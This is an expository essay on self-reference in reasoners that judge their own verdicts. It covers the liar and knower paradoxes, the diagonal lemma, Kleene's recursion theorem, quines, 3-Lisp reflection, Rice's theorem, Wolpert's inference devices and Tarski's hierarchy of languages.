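# Can a reasoner judge and revise its own judgements? Self-reference in embedded reasoners

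## What it means for a reasoner to judge its own judgements

A reasoner is any system that sorts statements or cases and acts on the result, such as a person, a program, or an idealised agent in a logician's proof. It may have to sort its own earlier results, as when a doctor reviews last week's diagnosis or a program that labels photographs receives its own log as input. The study of self-reference in embedded reasoners concerns what happens when a reasoner is part of the world it describes, so that each judgement it makes is another fact it may have to judge. The subject draws on logic, epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief) and agent foundations, the attempt to develop exact theories of what a rational agent is.

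The oldest part of the problem is the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true" and which historians often credit to Eubulides the Megarian in the fourth century BC. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski turned sentences of this kind into exact mathematical tools. In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague found that knowledge produces a paradox much like the one about truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) recounts. Anyone who wanted to build a machine that reasons about what it knows therefore faced the problem too.

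### A reasoner with a list

A reasoner might work through a numbered list of statements and give each one a verdict of "accept" or "reject". Item 17 reads "The animal in photograph 17 is a cat", and the reasoner accepts it. Some later items are about the verdicts themselves. Item 40 reads "The reasoner accepted item 17", and item 41 reads "The verdict on item 17 was a mistake". Item 17 belongs to the object level, where the reasoner judges things in the world, and items 40 and 41 belong to the meta-level, where it judges those judgements.

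A reasoner that can ask whether it was wrong to label item 17 a cat, and act on the answer, has three separate abilities. It can represent its past verdict as something to reason about. It can assess that verdict against a standard for good verdicts, such as whether the photograph showed enough of the animal. It can then change either the label on item 17 or the standard itself, for instance by no longer treating pointed ears as sufficient. Changing the standard, unlike changing one label, can overturn the verdicts on hundreds of other items, and possibly the assessment that prompted the change.

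Representing a judgement, checking it and revising it are separate abilities. A program may store all its verdicts but have no way to check them, and an auditor may find a verdict unjustified but lack the authority to reverse it. *From Prediction to Self* (2026), which built small neural systems one component at a time, found that a system could use its own action to predict what it would observe next even though its lasting internal state held no readable record of that action. The networks were minimal, so the result shows only that a system can use its own act without representing it.

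*Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) describes a case that calls for all three abilities in turn. A robot knows where the black, dotted and white blocks are. Someone adds a striped block without updating the robot's knowledge, then asks the robot to put the striped block on the dotted one. The sensible response is to ask where the striped block is. To do this, the robot must inspect its own knowledge, find it insufficient for the task, and set about adding to it.

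### Why most self-judgement is harmless

Items 40 and 41 cause no trouble, because the chain of references from each one ends at something other than a verdict. Item 41 is about the verdict on item 17, and item 17 is about a photograph, which is not about any verdict. Bolander makes this idea precise with a graph that has a node for each sentence and an arrow from each sentence to every sentence it refers to. The arrows from "the robot knows that it does not know that the black block is on the dotted block" lead step by step to "the black block is on the dotted block", where they stop. Bolander calls a sentence self-referential if the arrows lead from it back to itself.

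Des Rivières and Levesque proved that a reasoner can make a large class of ordinary self-judgements without contradiction. A self-aware reasoner might be expected to satisfy certain principles, such as that whatever it knows is true and that it knows the consequences of what it knows. A full set of such principles is inconsistent when applied to every sentence, but consistent when applied only to "regular" sentences. Roughly, a sentence is regular if every mention of knowledge in it applies to one particular, spelled-out sentence, as in "I do not know that the striped block is on the white block". The theorem doesn't cover "Some of my beliefs are false", because that sentence is about beliefs in general.

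General statements deserve the caution because they can apply to themselves when nobody intends it. Suppose that Bolander's robot records its ignorance as "No sentence that I know is about the striped block". This sentence mentions the striped block, so on a natural reading it is about the striped block. If the robot knows the sentence, then the sentence is true, so the robot does not know it. The designer who wrote the sentence only wanted to note a gap in the robot's information. Bolander repairs the example with a more careful definition of "about". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) has a classroom version, due to Charles Parsons, in which someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard that happens to be in room 101.

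A sentence can refer to itself without being paradoxical. For example, a reasoner can count the five words in "This sentence contains four words" and reject it as false.

### The hard case

Let D be item 60, which reads "The reasoner rejects item 60". D is a diagonal sentence, meaning a sentence about the verdict on itself. Let A(D) mean "the reasoner accepts D" and R(D) mean "the reasoner rejects D", so that D is true exactly when R(D) holds. If the reasoner gives every item a verdict, accepts only truths and rejects only falsehoods, a contradiction follows.

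1. Either A(D) or R(D), because every item gets a verdict.
2. Suppose A(D).
3. Then D is true, because the reasoner accepts only truths.
4. If D is true, then R(D) holds, because that is the content of D.
5. Then D is false, because the reasoner rejects only falsehoods. This contradicts line 3.
6. Suppose instead R(D).
7. Then D is false, because the reasoner rejects only falsehoods.
8. But R(D) is the content of D, so D is true. This contradicts line 7.
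9. Lines 2 to 5 and lines 6 to 8 cover both cases in line 1, so D is both true and false.

In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. A reasoner that reached line 9 and kept using classical rules could then accept that photograph 17 shows a whale.

The derivation rests on four demands, and no reasoner can meet them all:

- The reasoner can express sentences such as D.
- It gives each sentence a verdict.
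- Its verdicts are correct.
- Logic is two-valued: every sentence is true or false, and none is both.

Giving up any one of the four assumptions removes the contradiction, but each option has a drawback. If the reasoner leaves item 60 unmarked, D is false, since no rejection took place. A second reasoner can then correctly reject D, but the first never can. If the reasoner may make mistakes, it can mark item 60 either way, but it will be wrong about that item, an error it can foresee but not avoid. Removing item 60 from the list restricts what the reasoner can express about itself. Allowing D to be neither true nor false, or both true and false, means giving up some of the ordinary rules of inference for every other item too, unless the reasoner can tell which items those rules are safe for.

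The traditional liar argument has the same structure, with truth in place of verdicts. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses excluded middle (either a sentence or its negation holds) and the rules of capture (from a sentence, infer that it is true) and release (from the truth of a sentence, infer the sentence). The reasoner has one advantage, because classical logic requires every sentence to be true or not true, but whoever builds a reasoner can always let it leave some items neither accepted nor rejected.

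Leaving an item undecided, in the third tray, also has limits. Suppose item 61 is "The reasoner does not accept item 61". A correct reasoner cannot accept it, because accepting it would make it false. So the reasoner does not accept it, which makes item 61 true, and the reasoner has failed to accept a truth. But the reasoner can follow this short argument, and then it seems to have excellent grounds for accepting item 61. This is essentially the paradox of the knower, which Kaplan and Montague found.

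### How a sentence comes to mention itself

A tempting remedy is to ban the phrase "this sentence", along with any item that cites its own number. The ban does not work, and a small example shows why. Suppose that the reasoner also keeps a numbered list of templates, which are sentences with a gap marked x. Template 8 reads:

"The reasoner rejects the sentence you get by filling template x with the number x."

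Fill it with the number 8:

"The reasoner rejects the sentence you get by filling template 8 with the number 8."

The finished sentence contains neither the word "this" nor its own number, only the number of a template. Yet anyone who follows its instruction and fills template 8 with 8 gets the same sentence back. *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* constructs a similar sentence in everyday language, which also refers to itself by substitution instead of by a word like "this".

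The diagonal lemma is the general form of this trick. Gödel's method of coding gives every formula a number, much as the list does. Write ⌜F⌝ for the code number of a formula F. Let S be any theory that includes elementary arithmetic, and let φ(x) be any formula with one gap, expressing some property of sentences. Then there is a sentence D such that

S ⊢ D ↔ φ(⌜D⌝)

where "S ⊢" means that S proves what follows. In words: for any property that the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the statement that this very sentence has the property. The proof retraces the template example.

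1. Let diag(u) be the code of what you get by taking the formula with code u and putting the number u into its gap. This is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express it.
2. Let B(u) be the formula "there is a v such that v = diag(u) and φ(v)". B plays the part of template 8.
3. Let b be the code of B(u), and let D be B(b). This is the step of filling template 8 with 8.
4. By the definition of diag, diag(b) is the code of B(b), which is ⌜D⌝.
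5. D is therefore the statement that the sentence with code ⌜D⌝ has property φ. S can check the computation in step 4, and so it proves the equivalence.

The construction is not circular. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026), which gives the proof in this compact form, points out that the formula B exists before anyone substitutes its code, so no step presupposes a sentence that hasn't been constructed yet. D contains the code number of its template rather than its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*, the usual coding schemes make it impossible for a sentence to contain its own code number.

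With "the reasoner rejects x" as φ, the lemma delivers D ↔ R(⌜D⌝), which is all that the nine-line derivation needed. Any reasoner whose language covers elementary arithmetic and has a predicate for its own verdicts can therefore express the hard case, whatever phrases its designer forbids. (With "x is not true" as φ, the same lemma yields Tarski's theorem that such a language cannot consistently contain its own classical truth predicate.)

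Bolander shows that a reasoner with perfect knowledge of its own beliefs is inconsistent, even if none of its other beliefs beyond arithmetic have to be correct. Suppose the reasoner believes arithmetic and the logical consequences of its beliefs, and never believes both a sentence and its negation. Suppose also that whenever it believes something, it believes that it does, and whenever it does not, it believes that it does not. By the lemma, there is a sentence β equivalent to "I do not believe β". If the reasoner believed β, it would believe by logic that it does not believe β, and by introspection that it does, so it would believe both a sentence and its negation. It therefore does not believe β. By introspection, it then believes that it does not believe β. But that belief is equivalent to β, so it also believes β, which is a contradiction.

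### None, several or exactly one

To see why item 60 breaks down when item 41 does not, we can have the reasoner test its own verdicts. The reasoner starts with provisional verdicts, works out which sentences would be true if those were its actual verdicts, and then marks the true ones "accept" and the false ones "reject". An assignment of verdicts that this procedure returns unchanged is called a fixed point. Correct verdicts on every item must form a fixed point.

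For a single item there are two possible inputs and two possible outputs, which leaves room for only four patterns.

| Item | "Accept" turns into | "Reject" turns into | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The reasoner rejects this item" | reject | accept | none |
| "The reasoner accepts this item" | accept | reject | two |
| "The animal in photograph 17 is a cat" (it is) | accept | accept | one |
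| "The animal in photograph 17 is a dog" (it is not) | reject | reject | one |

An ordinary item has exactly one fixed point, because the photograph settles the verdict whatever the reasoner provisionally thought. "The reasoner accepts this item", a relative of what logicians call the truth-teller, has two. Either verdict would be correct once the reasoner reached it, so observing the world can't help the reasoner choose between them. Such a sentence is ungrounded, meaning that nobody can trace its verdict back to facts that are not themselves verdicts. The choice of verdict is therefore arbitrary, and a search for contradictions would never reveal this problem.

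Longer loops behave in the same three ways. *Revisiting the Aerts-Broekaert-Smets quantum model of the liar paradox* (2026) sets out the cases for two sentences. If each sentence states that the other is true, there are two consistent assignments, both true or both false. If each states that the other is false, there are also two, each with one sentence true and the other false. If one states that the other is true, and the other states that the first is false, there is no consistent assignment, and anyone who reasons around the loop reverses their verdict each time. In general, a loop has two consistent assignments, or fixed points, if it contains an even number of denials, and none if it contains an odd number.

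A defective loop is also hard to find, because a reasoner that checks it a few items at a time will see nothing wrong. *Contextuality* (2020) treats a cycle of n liar-like sentences as n equations and observes that any n − 1 of them have a common solution, although all n together do not. An infinite list can fail even without a loop. Stephen Yablo described an endless sequence in which each sentence is the claim that all later ones are untrue, and it has no consistent assignment of truth values. A finite list without loops always has one, since the reasoner can start from the items that refer to no others and work back.

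Logicians also call the diagonal lemma the fixed-point lemma, because D is in a sense a fixed point of the property φ. A fixed point in this sense is easy to confuse with a stable verdict. The lemma guarantees that for every property there is a sentence of the required kind, but not that the sentence has a stable verdict. The paradox arises when the sentence exists but no stable verdict does. Whether a stable verdict exists also depends on which verdicts one allows. *The Liar and Related Paradoxes* shows that if truth values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then under mild continuity conditions every finite system of such sentences has at least one solution. For D the solution is ½, the only number equal to one minus itself. It is less clear how a reasoner should use a value of ½ when it has to put item 60 in one tray or the other.

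### What "embedded" adds

So far, the reasoner has judged its own judgements only because someone put them on its list. An embedded reasoner encounters them anyway, because it is part of the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters to show the difference. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy acts in the real world, so her choice is part of the environment she is trying to predict. She is smaller than that environment, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it, and there is no clear boundary where her inputs and outputs begin.

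Much of the standard theory of rational agents describes agents like Alexei. The best-known idealisation is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that considers every computable environment and acts to maximise expected reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter, because it reasons as though nothing in the environment could overwrite the way it chooses. Such an agent's subject matter doesn't include its own verdicts, so it can drop the demand to express D without losing anything it cares about. Emmy can't drop that demand, because a model of the world that omitted her own judgements would omit facts that affect what happens next.

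Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the consequence with a map. Suppose you must draw an accurate map of a road still under construction, but the builders will see your map and deliberately build a road that doesn't match it. No map you draw can be accurate. This is a physical version of item 60, without a paradoxical sentence. The other two outcomes occur if the builders behave differently. If they follow whatever map they receive, many maps are accurate, and the terrain doesn't determine which one you should draw. If they ignore the map, exactly one is accurate, and you are in the same position as Alexei.

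Researchers have since tried to define precise versions of Emmy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. The paper shows that these predictions converge on the truth if the real universe is among the agent's hypotheses, which is a demanding condition when that universe includes the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct approach, a variant of AIXI that uses one probability distribution for both actions and observations. They proved that, for some sequences of actions, it never properly learns an environment that simply returns each action as the reward. In the proof, an adversary picks the actions, and the agent's own policy might never produce such a sequence. A normalised version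 of the distribution does learn every deterministic environment. An agent can therefore treat its own actions as ordinary facts, but guarantees that held for an agent outside its environment need to be proved again, and some of them fail.

There are four main views on how a reasoner can judge itself consistently. The first is that it can judge a verdict only from a higher level than the one at which it made the verdict. The second leaves some of its verdicts about itself open, the third lets some verdicts keep changing forever, and the fourth replaces acceptance and rejection with degrees of belief. People disagree on four further questions, whichever view they hold. One is whether a reasoner can trust its own conclusions in general, which Löb's theorem makes harder than it looks. The others are how it should revise beliefs about its own beliefs, whether it should give up a conclusion or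 its assessment of that conclusion when the two conflict, and whether its standard of assessment must be open to revision.

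## How a system can describe itself and what the description leaves out

An embedded reasoner is smaller than the world it belongs to, so it cannot hold an exact copy of that world. It can still hold an exact description of its program, meaning the fixed instructions it runs. Holding an exact description of its state, meaning everything in its memory and parts at a given moment, is much closer to impossible. The description would be part of that state, so it would seem to need a description of itself, which would need another, and so on forever.

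### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that prints its own complete text. The obvious attempt is a program of the form "print Q". *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) explains that this fails because the program prints only Q, which is shorter than the whole program. Adding the missing word "print" to Q also lengthens the program, so the output is still too short.

The solution is to store a description of one part of the program and use it twice. Here is a quine in English:

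Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks:"

The words before the quotation are the instructions, and the quotation is the data. Anyone who follows the instructions does two things:

1. They print the data without quotation marks. The data has the same wording as the instructions, so this reproduces the instructions.
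2. They print the data again with quotation marks, which reproduces the data.

The result is the complete original line. There is no regress, because the quotation describes only the instructions, and the instructions rebuild the quotation. John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine works the same way. The machine follows a stored description to build a new machine, then copies the description into the new machine without interpreting it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives both the quine and von Neumann's machine from a single theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938.

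### Kleene's recursion theorem

Give every program a number, and write φₑ for the function that program number e computes. Let f be any computable rule that turns each program number into another, such as a rule for rewriting programs. Kleene's recursion theorem states that there is always a program e such that

φₑ = φ_f(e)

For any way of rewriting programs, some program behaves the same after the rewriting as before. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) gives a short proof.

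1. For each number x, let q(x) be the following program: "Run program x on the number x. If it stops with a result v, run program v on the input." Writing this program down is mechanical, even when program x never stops.
2. Applying q and then f is also mechanical, so some program b does it. Given x, program b returns f(q(x)).
3. Let e be q(b). By step 1, e runs b on b, gets f(q(b)), which is f(e), and then behaves like program f(e).

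Running b on its own number is the same move as filling template 8 with the number 8, which produced the diagonal sentence.

The theorem lets a designer write any program as though it could read its own text. Suppose F is a program with two inputs, a program number x and an ordinary input z. Let f(x) be the program that, given z, runs F on x and z. The theorem then supplies a program e that behaves the same as f(e), so given z, it does what F does with e and z. If F prints its first input, e is a quine. If F searches its first input for a rule about pointed ears, e searches its own rules for one. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene's proof in essence constructed a self-reproducing program, years before there was a computer that could run it.

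The programs e and f(e) behave alike, but their texts can differ. For example, if f adds 1 to every program's number, the theorem still guarantees that two programs with consecutive numbers compute the same function. So a reasoner can have its own full text without being able to recognise every other text that would produce the same behaviour.

### 3-Lisp and the link between description and behaviour

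Suppose a program that labels photographs prints its own source code, finds the rule "pointed ears mean cat", and deletes the rule from the printout. Its labels don't change, because the program still runs the old rule, and the printout is now wrong. The printout also doesn't record how far the program had got, such as which photograph it was examining and what it had found there.

Brian Cantwell Smith, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, designed the programming language 3-Lisp to supply the missing causal link between a system and its description of itself. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Smith (1984) required this link to run in both directions, so that what the system does shows up in the description and a change to the description changes what the system does. Smith's example is a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist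 needs an account of what they were doing when they capsized, since a general description of themselves would be useless. Their new theory of paddling must also change how they paddle.

This link lets a reasoner revise itself by revising its self-description. The description has to follow the reasoner's behaviour, or the reasoner would be correcting an outdated or generic picture of itself. Changes to the description also have to change the behaviour, or the reasoner could reach the right conclusion about its rule for cats and go on mislabelling dogs. When both conditions hold, editing the rule in the description changes the rule itself, though a reasoner can install a worse rule this way just as easily as a better one.

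Smith built the link out of interpreters, which are programs that read the text of another program and carry it out. In 3-Lisp, an interpreter at level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, a copy of that interpreter at level 2 runs the one at level 1, and so on without end. Each interpreter keeps two records about the program below it. The "environment" lists what each variable currently stands for, and the "continuation" specifies what remains to be done once the current step has a result.

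Most procedures run at the level where a program calls them. A "reflective procedure" runs one level higher, as part of the interpreter, and receives the current expression, environment and continuation as ordinary data. It can inspect these and decide what happens next. One of Smith's examples checks whether a variable currently has a value. Another ends the whole computation by discarding the continuation. Because a reflective procedure keeps its own records one level up, it can examine the program below without disturbing itself. Smith had found that debugging tools could disturb themselves, so their programmers had to take care to make them avoid their own records.

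No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but almost all of them have nothing unusual to do. Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, calls a level "boring" if it only runs the standard interpreter's code. A program's degree of introspection is the smallest number m such that every level above m is boring. An ordinary program has degree 1, and a program whose own reflective procedures run at level 1 has degree 2. The machine can therefore begin by running the program directly, as if its degree were 1. When the program needs another level, the machine adds one interpreter and either starts again or works out what state that interpreter would have been in and continues from there. This gives every program with a finite degree of introspection the levels it needs. Smith's complete implementation took about 50 lines of code.

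Removing a level is riskier than adding one. Each extra interpreter typically slows the program down by orders of magnitude, so dropping a level once it becomes boring again saves time. But des Rivières warns that the user's code may have left a "time bomb" at the higher level, which will matter only later. In general, it seems very difficult to tell whether dropping the level is safe.

Even 3-Lisp's description of itself is selective. Smith says a description "absorbs" a feature when it relies on that feature without spelling it out. A logician absorbs "and" by explaining that "P and Q" is true when P is true and Q is true. 3-Lisp's description spells out environments and continuations, but absorbs whatever makes the computation run. Des Rivières adds error handling, input and output, and memory recycling to the absorbed features. A program can't revise these features by editing its self-description,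 because the description doesn't cover them. A designer can make the description cover more of them, but has to choose which ones in advance. Smith's 1984 paper gave no mathematical account of what 3-Lisp programs mean. Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, later described the tower without using reflection.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

A reasoner that has its own text may still fail to predict its own verdict. Let H be any program that reads the text of another program and predicts whether it will output "accept" or "reject". By the recursion theorem, there is a program C that obtains its own text, runs H on it, and outputs the opposite of what H predicts, so any prediction H makes about C is wrong. If H never answers, C never outputs anything, and H has made no prediction. This happens if H works by running the program it is given, because C runs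 H, which runs C again, without end.

So no predictor is right about every program that can consult it, and this applies even to a program's predictor of itself. Anyone who waits for H's answer can still predict C by reversing it. C can also record its verdict afterwards and read the record without error. Learning of a prediction doesn't always make it wrong. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, rejects an earlier claim that a prediction about someone's future can never allow for the effect of their learning it, and cites adaptive control theory as a refutation. A prediction that takes its own effect into account is a fixed point, and C defeats H only because C's designer made sure it has none.

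### Rice's theorem

Some questions about a program concern its text, such as whether it contains the word "ears", and others concern its behaviour, such as whether it ever accepts a false statement of arithmetic. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly answer a question about behaviour for every program, unless the answer is always the same. The recursion theorem gives a quick proof.

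1. Suppose that a program T always stops and correctly answers whether a given program has some behavioural property. Let a be a program that has the property, and b one that lacks it.
2. Let f(x) be b if T answers "yes" about x, and a if T answers "no".
3. By the recursion theorem, some program e behaves exactly like f(e).
4. If T answers "yes" about e, then e behaves like b and lacks the property. If T answers "no", then e behaves like a and has it. T is wrong either way.

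The theorem matters most for revision. A reasoner considering a new rule for its verdicts would like to know whether the rule will ever lead it to accept a falsehood. No general test can settle this for every rule it might consider. But the reasoner may be able to prove that a particular rule is safe, and it may adopt only rules it has proved safe, though it will then turn down some rules that are in fact safe. It can also run a rule on a thousand old photographs for a fixed time and compare the labels with the correct ones. Checking a log of past verdicts is easier still, because those computations have already stopped.

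### What an observer inside a system can distinguish

Rice's theorem limits what programs can compute. An observer's size imposes a separate limit, no matter how well the observer can compute. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) showed that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not they evolve deterministically.

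Suppose, for example, that an observer has 4 possible states and the rest of the system has 3, and that these can occur in any combination. The whole system then has 12 possible states. The observer can register a difference only by being in a different state itself, so it can tell apart at most 4 of the 12. A similar limit applies however many states there are. If two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer, the observer is in the same state in both and cannot tell them apart. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* expresses this as a map from the states of the whole system to the states of the observer. It also disputes one of Breuer's quantum conclusions, arguing that an observer could learn more from a series of individual events than from their statistics. This dispute does not affect the classical example above.

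*Information Systems Self-description* reports that any system's self-description is always incomplete. A program can still contain its own text because the text is a small, fixed part of the system, which a quine rebuilds from an even smaller part. The system's full present state, by contrast, includes whatever the observer is using to register it.

Breuer's theorem concerns present states, so it does not rule out a log of past ones. After accepting item 17, a reasoner can write "accept" in its log and read the entry the next day. The log must be selective, because an observer with 4 states can never tell apart more than 4 possibilities, past or present. It also lags, because reading an entry is a new event that the log does not yet contain.

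*Undecidable classical properties of observers* argues that an observer that perfectly observes some property cannot also perfectly observe that it does so. A flawless outside examiner would not help, because the observer would still have to read the examiner's report and might misread it. A reasoner can therefore read its log with perfect reliability but be unable to establish this with the same reliability.

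### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert treats prediction, observation and memory together. Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U: a setup X, which specifies the device's configuration and the question it must answer, and a conclusion Y, which is 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". A device infers a quantity if, for every question of the form "Does the quantity have this value?", there is a setup such that the device answers correctly in every history with that setup.

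No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup for the question "Is your answer no?" that guarantees a correct answer. In every history with that setup, the device's answer Y would have to equal −Y, which is impossible because Y is either 1 or −1. This is a physical form of the diagonal sentence, and it does not depend on the device's computing power. It applies even to a device that could solve problems no computer can solve, or one loaded with the correct answer in advance.

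A question about the past can raise the same difficulty. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and never lead two different states to the same later state. Someone could ask a recording device, "Was the universe yesterday in a state that leads to your answering no now?" Neither answer can be correct, because yesterday's state determines today's answer. Wolpert concludes that no recording device can be infallible for all questions, although for any single quantity there is some possible device that infers it. "Did the reasoner accept item 17 yesterday?" does not raise the difficulty as long as the device's present answer can match the record.

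Two devices cannot both infer each other if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. If the first is set up to answer "Is the other's answer yes?" and the second to answer "Is the other's answer no?", then for both to be correct, the first's answer must match the second's and the second's must be the opposite of the first's. No pair of answers meets both conditions, as in the two-sentence loop with a single denial. Two reasoners therefore can't escape the limit on self-inference by each infallibly predicting the other.

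Two devices can infer each other reasonably well if some errors are acceptable. Suppose each device has two setups, and an independent fair coin toss chooses which one it uses. Each device's score is its best performance at inferring the other, from 0 for guessing to 1 for always being right. Wolpert's formula implies that the product of the two scores is at most ¼. Both devices can score ½, which means being right three times out of four, but if one is always right, the other can do no better than guess.

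Wolpert also defines a more demanding relation, strong inference, in which one device can bring about any setup of another and correctly infer what the other concludes from it. If one device strongly infers a second, and the second strongly infers a third, the first strongly infers the third. No two devices can strongly infer each other, a result that *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates. If every setup of a device is compatible with at least three histories, some mathematically possible device strongly infers it, though the laws of physics may not allow anyone to build one.

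## The view that verdicts can only be judged from a higher level

A Wolpert device cannot infer its own conclusion, but another device sometimes can. Tarski's answer to the liar paradox similarly separates a language from the higher-level language used to say which of its sentences are true. On this view, a reasoner may judge any verdict, but only from a level above the one where it reached the verdict. Courts of appeal similarly review the rulings of lower courts but not their own.

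### Tarski's theorem

Tarski proved that some such division is unavoidable in classical logic. His undefinability theorem states that no formula T(x) in the language of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of that language's true sentences. The proof is short given the diagonal lemma.

1. Suppose that T(x) is such a formula. Then for every sentence A, T(⌜A⌝) is true exactly when A is true.
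2. Apply the lemma to the formula "not T(x)". It supplies a sentence D such that arithmetic proves D ↔ ¬T(⌜D⌝).
3. Arithmetic proves only truths, so D is true exactly when T(⌜D⌝) is not true.
4. By line 1, T(⌜D⌝) is true exactly when D is true. So D is true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible.

A reasoner limited to the language of arithmetic therefore cannot define what makes a verdict on a sentence of that language correct. The limit extends to some degrees of belief. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) discusses a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, then "x has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth. No formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so none can define the probabilities, and no program can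 compute them.

Mercier and colleagues note that, for any fixed number n, arithmetic can define truth for the sentences that begin with "there is" and have at most n alternating blocks of "there is" and "for every". But no single formula in arithmetic works for every n.

### A ladder of languages

Tarski's remedy was to put the truth predicate for a language L₀ (the object language) into a richer language L₁ (the metalanguage), which contains L₀. A definition in L₁ can cover every sentence of L₀, but defining truth for the sentences of L₁ requires a third language, L₂, and so on.

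The reasoner's list can be divided into levels in the same way. L₀ contains item 17, "The animal in photograph 17 is a cat", and other statements that never mention verdicts. L₁ adds the words "accepts₁" and "rejects₁", which apply only to statements of L₀. Item 40 becomes "The reasoner accepted₁ item 17". This statement belongs to L₁, so any verdict on it must use "accepts₂" or "rejects₂".

Item 60 was "The reasoner rejects item 60", and its verb now needs a subscript. With "rejects₁", item 60 contains a word of L₁, so the lowest rejection it can receive is a rejection₂, and with "rejects₂" it is a rejection₃. Whatever the subscript, the sentence can never receive the verdict it mentions, so nobody can form the sentence that led to the nine-line contradiction.

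According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many current versions of the view treat self-referential sentences as grammatical but do not apply the principles of truth to them. Similarly, the reasoner could keep "The reasoner rejects₁ item 60" on its list. The sentence is false because the reasoner never rejected₁ it, and the reasoner can reject₂ it without contradiction. Levels therefore let the same reasoner correctly reject item 60, which only a second reasoner could do without them.

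The case for levels is that they require little change to logic. Every sentence is still true or false, every ordinary rule of inference still holds, and the reasoner has a higher level from which to assess each verdict. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, called this the orthodox approach and considered it the only one then worked out in detail. Levels also remove the element of luck, because if each sentence's level is part of its form, a designer can confirm that the sentence is safe from paradox by reading it, without knowing what anyone else has said.

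Separating levels prevents contradictory verdicts more reliably than arbitrary ones. Σ₁ sentences are arithmetical claims that there is a number with some property a program can check. The claim that a Σ₁ sentence is true can itself be written as a Σ₁ sentence, and Kripke noted that this lets us build a sentence similar to "This sentence is true" inside ordinary arithmetic. We can't build the liar, "This sentence is not true", in the same way, because the claim that a Σ₁ sentence is not true can't in general be written as a Σ₁ sentence.

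### Knowledge as a predicate or as an operator

A designer can also avoid the hard case by treating knowledge as an operator instead of a predicate. In "The reasoner knows the sentence 'Snow is white'", knowledge is a predicate, which attaches to the name of a sentence and is written K(⌜A⌝). In "The reasoner knows that snow is white", it can be an operator, which attaches to the sentence itself and is written □A. Kaplan and Montague's paradox of the knower is the main reason for preferring the operator.

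Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, gives a version that needs only three principles:

- Whatever the reasoner knows is true: K(⌜A⌝) → A.
- The reasoner knows some simple tautology T, such as "If it is raining, it is raining".
- If B is deducible from A, then a reasoner that knows A also knows B.

All three sound harmless, at least for an idealised reasoner. Together with arithmetic they are inconsistent.

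1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence G such that G ↔ ¬K(⌜G⌝).
2. By the first principle, K(⌜G⌝) implies G, and G implies ¬K(⌜G⌝).
3. So K(⌜G⌝) implies its own negation, which proves ¬K(⌜G⌝).
4. By line 1, this proves G.
5. Since G is provable, it is deducible from any premise, including T.
6. The reasoner knows T, so by the third principle it knows G. This contradicts line 3.

Instead of the second principle, Kaplan and Montague's original argument used a stronger assumption, that the reasoner knows the first principle. Neither version requires perfect introspection, which Bolander's inconsistent reasoner has. The argument also applies to much more than knowledge. The logician Richmond Thomason listed other readings of K that make the principles tempting, including "is certain", "can be demonstrated" and "follows from what I know".

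In 1963 Montague extended the result to necessity. He showed that a theory that includes elementary arithmetic and a predicate N is inconsistent if it proves N(⌜A⌝) → A for every sentence A, and also proves N(⌜A⌝) whenever it proves A. The first four lines of the argument above, with N in place of K, prove both ¬N(⌜G⌝) and G. Because the theory proves G, it also proves N(⌜G⌝), which is a contradiction. Montague concluded that anyone who treats necessity as a predicate of sentences must give up almost all of modal logic, the logic of notions such as necessity and knowledge.

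The operator avoids contradiction because the diagonal lemma needs a formula with a gap for a number, and □ has no such gap. It applies to a complete sentence. In □□A, the inner box expresses a verdict on A and the outer box a verdict on □A, so the order of the boxes shows the levels. A proof by Evan Conyers, which Grim mentions, shows that if arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when the operator is added. The proof erases every □. The principle □A → A becomes A → A, □T becomes T, and the third principle becomes a statement that deducible conclusions follow. Any contradiction derived with the operator would therefore become a contradiction in plain arithmetic.

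An operator must be applied to a particular sentence, so a reasoner cannot use it to make a general claim such as "Some of my beliefs are false". Tarski's levels allow some general claims, such as "Some of my level-1 verdicts are false".

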